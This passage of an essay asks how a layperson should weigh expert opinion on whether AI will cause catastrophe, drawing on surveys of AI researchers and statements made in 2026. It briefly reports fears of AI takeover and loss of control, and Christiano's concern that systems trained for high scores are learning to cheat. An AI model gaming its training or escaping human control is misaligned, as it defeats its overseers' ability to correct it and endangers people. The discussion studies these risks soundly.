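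Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question, because it depends on how the systems work, what companies have an incentive to build and how governments respond. By Ballantyne's standard, an AI researcher, economist or philosopher who gives a confident answer to the whole question is trespassing.

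Trespassers may not notice that they are trespassing. Some AI researchers, for example, probably regard the social consequences of AI as part of their subject, since nobody else knows the technology as well. DiPaolo (2022) thinks Ballantyne's analysis is too limited and wants an account that explains what is wrong with trespassing even when trespassers don't acknowledge it.

Ballantyne thinks it is often fine to investigate a question outside your competence, as long as you don't hold confident opinions about it. The philosopher Al Mele went further and, when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, learned enough of their science to judge the claim. According to *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, experts in other fields should usually defer to epidemiologists, but the coronavirus was so urgent and unusual that some of these outside experts may have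 had a duty to judge for themselves. People who think AI is an emergency could say the same, but this would only give them a reason to look into the question and speak up, and wouldn't make them any more reliable.

Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* describes a litmus test that outsiders can use to tell whether a field deserves trust. Passengers can't check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Trust can then spread to fields that the tested field relies on, so people who trust nuclear engineers have a reason to trust theoretical physicists. AI research passes this test very well as a way of building systems that work, but the test doesn't cover what those systems will do to the world once they are much more capable than we are.

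### Fifty years of surveys

Researchers have asked AI specialists about this danger since at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Muehlhauser relied on a poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The groups gave similar median dates, between 2040 and 2050, for a 50% chance of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, but they disagreed about the consequences.

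| Group | Replied | Average probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| People at conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and the people who attended them were far more likely to reply. The overall figure of 18% therefore depends heavily on answers from people who already found the subject interesting. The technical groups gave figures less than half as high, though even 6% is above the level of concern that most press reports at the time attributed to AI researchers.

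Later surveys reached many more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on surveys in 2022 and 2023 of people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In 2023, 2,778 replied. They were asked to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%, as it had been in 2016 and 2022, although a separate survey in 2019 found 2%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though researchers expected such machines 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey. So seeing ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the average AI researcher more worried about extinction, at least at first.

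The dates depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. The extinction figures varied less. Grace and colleagues randomly gave people one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% when they asked about AI advances in general or about the next hundred years. It was 10% when they asked only about humans losing control of AI, which is odd, since that is just one way AI could cause extinction. But the difference is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Of those who got the general question, 47% said at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about losing control.

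Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 replied, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, participants were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Some bias could remain, but it would have to be large to change the overall result. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 31% of everyone invited, compared with 47% of those who replied.

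Grace's point about people who had hardly thought about the subject rebuts the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey as evidence from specialists. If people who have never considered a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer probably depends little on special knowledge. Most of Grace's respondents were much like Beckstead's generalists, giving a quick opinion on a matter outside their work. More than half of those asked said that other people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

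Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two further critics. Thomas Dietterich objects that some questions assumed machines would eventually do everything people do, so almost any answer could sound alarming. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complains that the organisers asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. This is a fair complaint, because people struggle to give a probability to something they can't picture. Still, the survey shows fairly clearly that AI researchers in 2023 did not think the danger was negligible.

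AI researchers were divided over what to do. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey on 7 November 2026 in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of the rise from 35% may come from the different wording, but researchers have moved a long way towards the fourth level of endorsement since 2015, when Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that both sceptics and the leaders of the AI risk movement thought anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot.

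### What specialists were saying in late 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They think their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace" that progress. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic. Their position is firmly at the second level but short of the fourth, because they want governments to be able to slow AI down but don't ask them to do it yet.

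In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on Twitter that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives choose milder words for the press. Others then gave their own figures. According to the notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

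These figures are much higher than the 5% in the surveys, but they come from people who chose to speak during a public dispute, so they are weak evidence of what a typical colleague thinks. They also cover different periods and conditions, so Hubinger and Williams might disagree only about whether governments will act.

Paul Christiano's views are more telling because he has changed his mind. In 2013 he was among the more hopeful people Muehlhauser quoted. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. *Forbes Australia* reported that he fears companies are training AI to earn high scores rather than to help people, and that the systems are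 learning to cheat. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

Dario Amodei wants something between the July letter and a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out the November plan that Sacks attacked, and also asked for independent evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. He opposes a general pause, but he delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

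Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with much of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, they accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect slow adaptation by people and organisations to limit AI's effects more than its abilities do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They would focus on making society better able to withstand harm rather than on the most capable models. Their disagreement with Christiano is partly about institutions, on which an AI researcher has no special authority. Kapoor and his colleagues also have to go outside their own expertise to make their case, because whether AI will soon be good at open-ended work is a question for AI research.

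### Knowledge and interest

Company insiders have seen systems that nobody else has, and most of them have money or careers at stake. Stories about dangerous AI can make a product sound powerful, and strict rules can keep smaller rivals out. But a slowdown would reduce a company's sales and the value of its employees' shares, so it isn't clear which way insiders' financial interests would bias them. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September, experts interviewed for TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* were skeptical, and China described the call as a Cold War tactic.

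Outsiders are poor judges of these motives. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that someone who trusts one expert over another because the other has financial interests usually can't tell which of the two is more compromised, and that trying to is itself close to trespassing. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's campaign, and anyone who knew that had a good reason to check his claims with a doctor who had no financial interest in them. With AI, though, it is hard to find a similarly independent expert.

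Academics are the obvious specialists to defer to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. They had less money at stake, but they also had less access to the newest systems, so we can't tell from the interviews whether financial interest or knowledge explains the difference.

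Nora can learn more from statements that involve some sacrifice. Coxon gave up his job, and his claim that the fear is "not a marketing stunt", quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), is easier to believe from someone who no longer benefits from the marketing. But resigning also brought him attention, with his posts reaching 24 million views, and people who leave quietly because they find the danger overblown don't make the news. Amodei's six-week delay was probably a sacrifice for Anthropic too, though a small one beside the risks he describes. These examples count against the idea that insiders are only pretending to worry. But sincere people can still be wrong, especially when they spend every day with colleagues who share their fears.

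### Does AI risk have a field now?

In 2013, the question of whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe had all the signs of a question without experts. Since then, companies have hired heads of alignment, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, and researchers can build a career on the subject. They can also test current systems for dangerous behaviour, so some of their work has agreed methods.

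They get feedback too, at least on how fast AI is improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The 81% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, far better than the 0.49 for the 30% forecast. A few dozen results like this would show which specialists understand the pace of progress.

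Nobody gets such feedback about catastrophe, and according to the review, surveys of experts also suffer from selection effects and depend on how the questions are framed. So AI risk is a field in the same sense as Lewis's subject, global biological catastrophes, in that people work on it full time but haven't settled on how to answer its largest question. One of Muehlhauser's commenters thought that anyone founding a new field should expect later researchers to revise its models radically, and should spend more time testing them than acting on them. That is sound advice when waiting does little harm, but if Christiano is right about three years, waiting could be the worst mistake to make.

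Lewis's rule for a divided field is to believe what the experts agree on and have little confidence about the rest. Specialists now largely agree that the danger deserves serious study, and most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. They disagree about whether the figure is nearer 5% or 50%, how soon a catastrophe could come and how far to slow down. Nora should ask specialists first about what AI systems can do and how hard they are to control, and trust their answers more than those of any group of graduates. She still needs generalists for the parts of the question that depend on governments, companies and public opinion, and for deciding how much to trust a specialist who answers the whole question.
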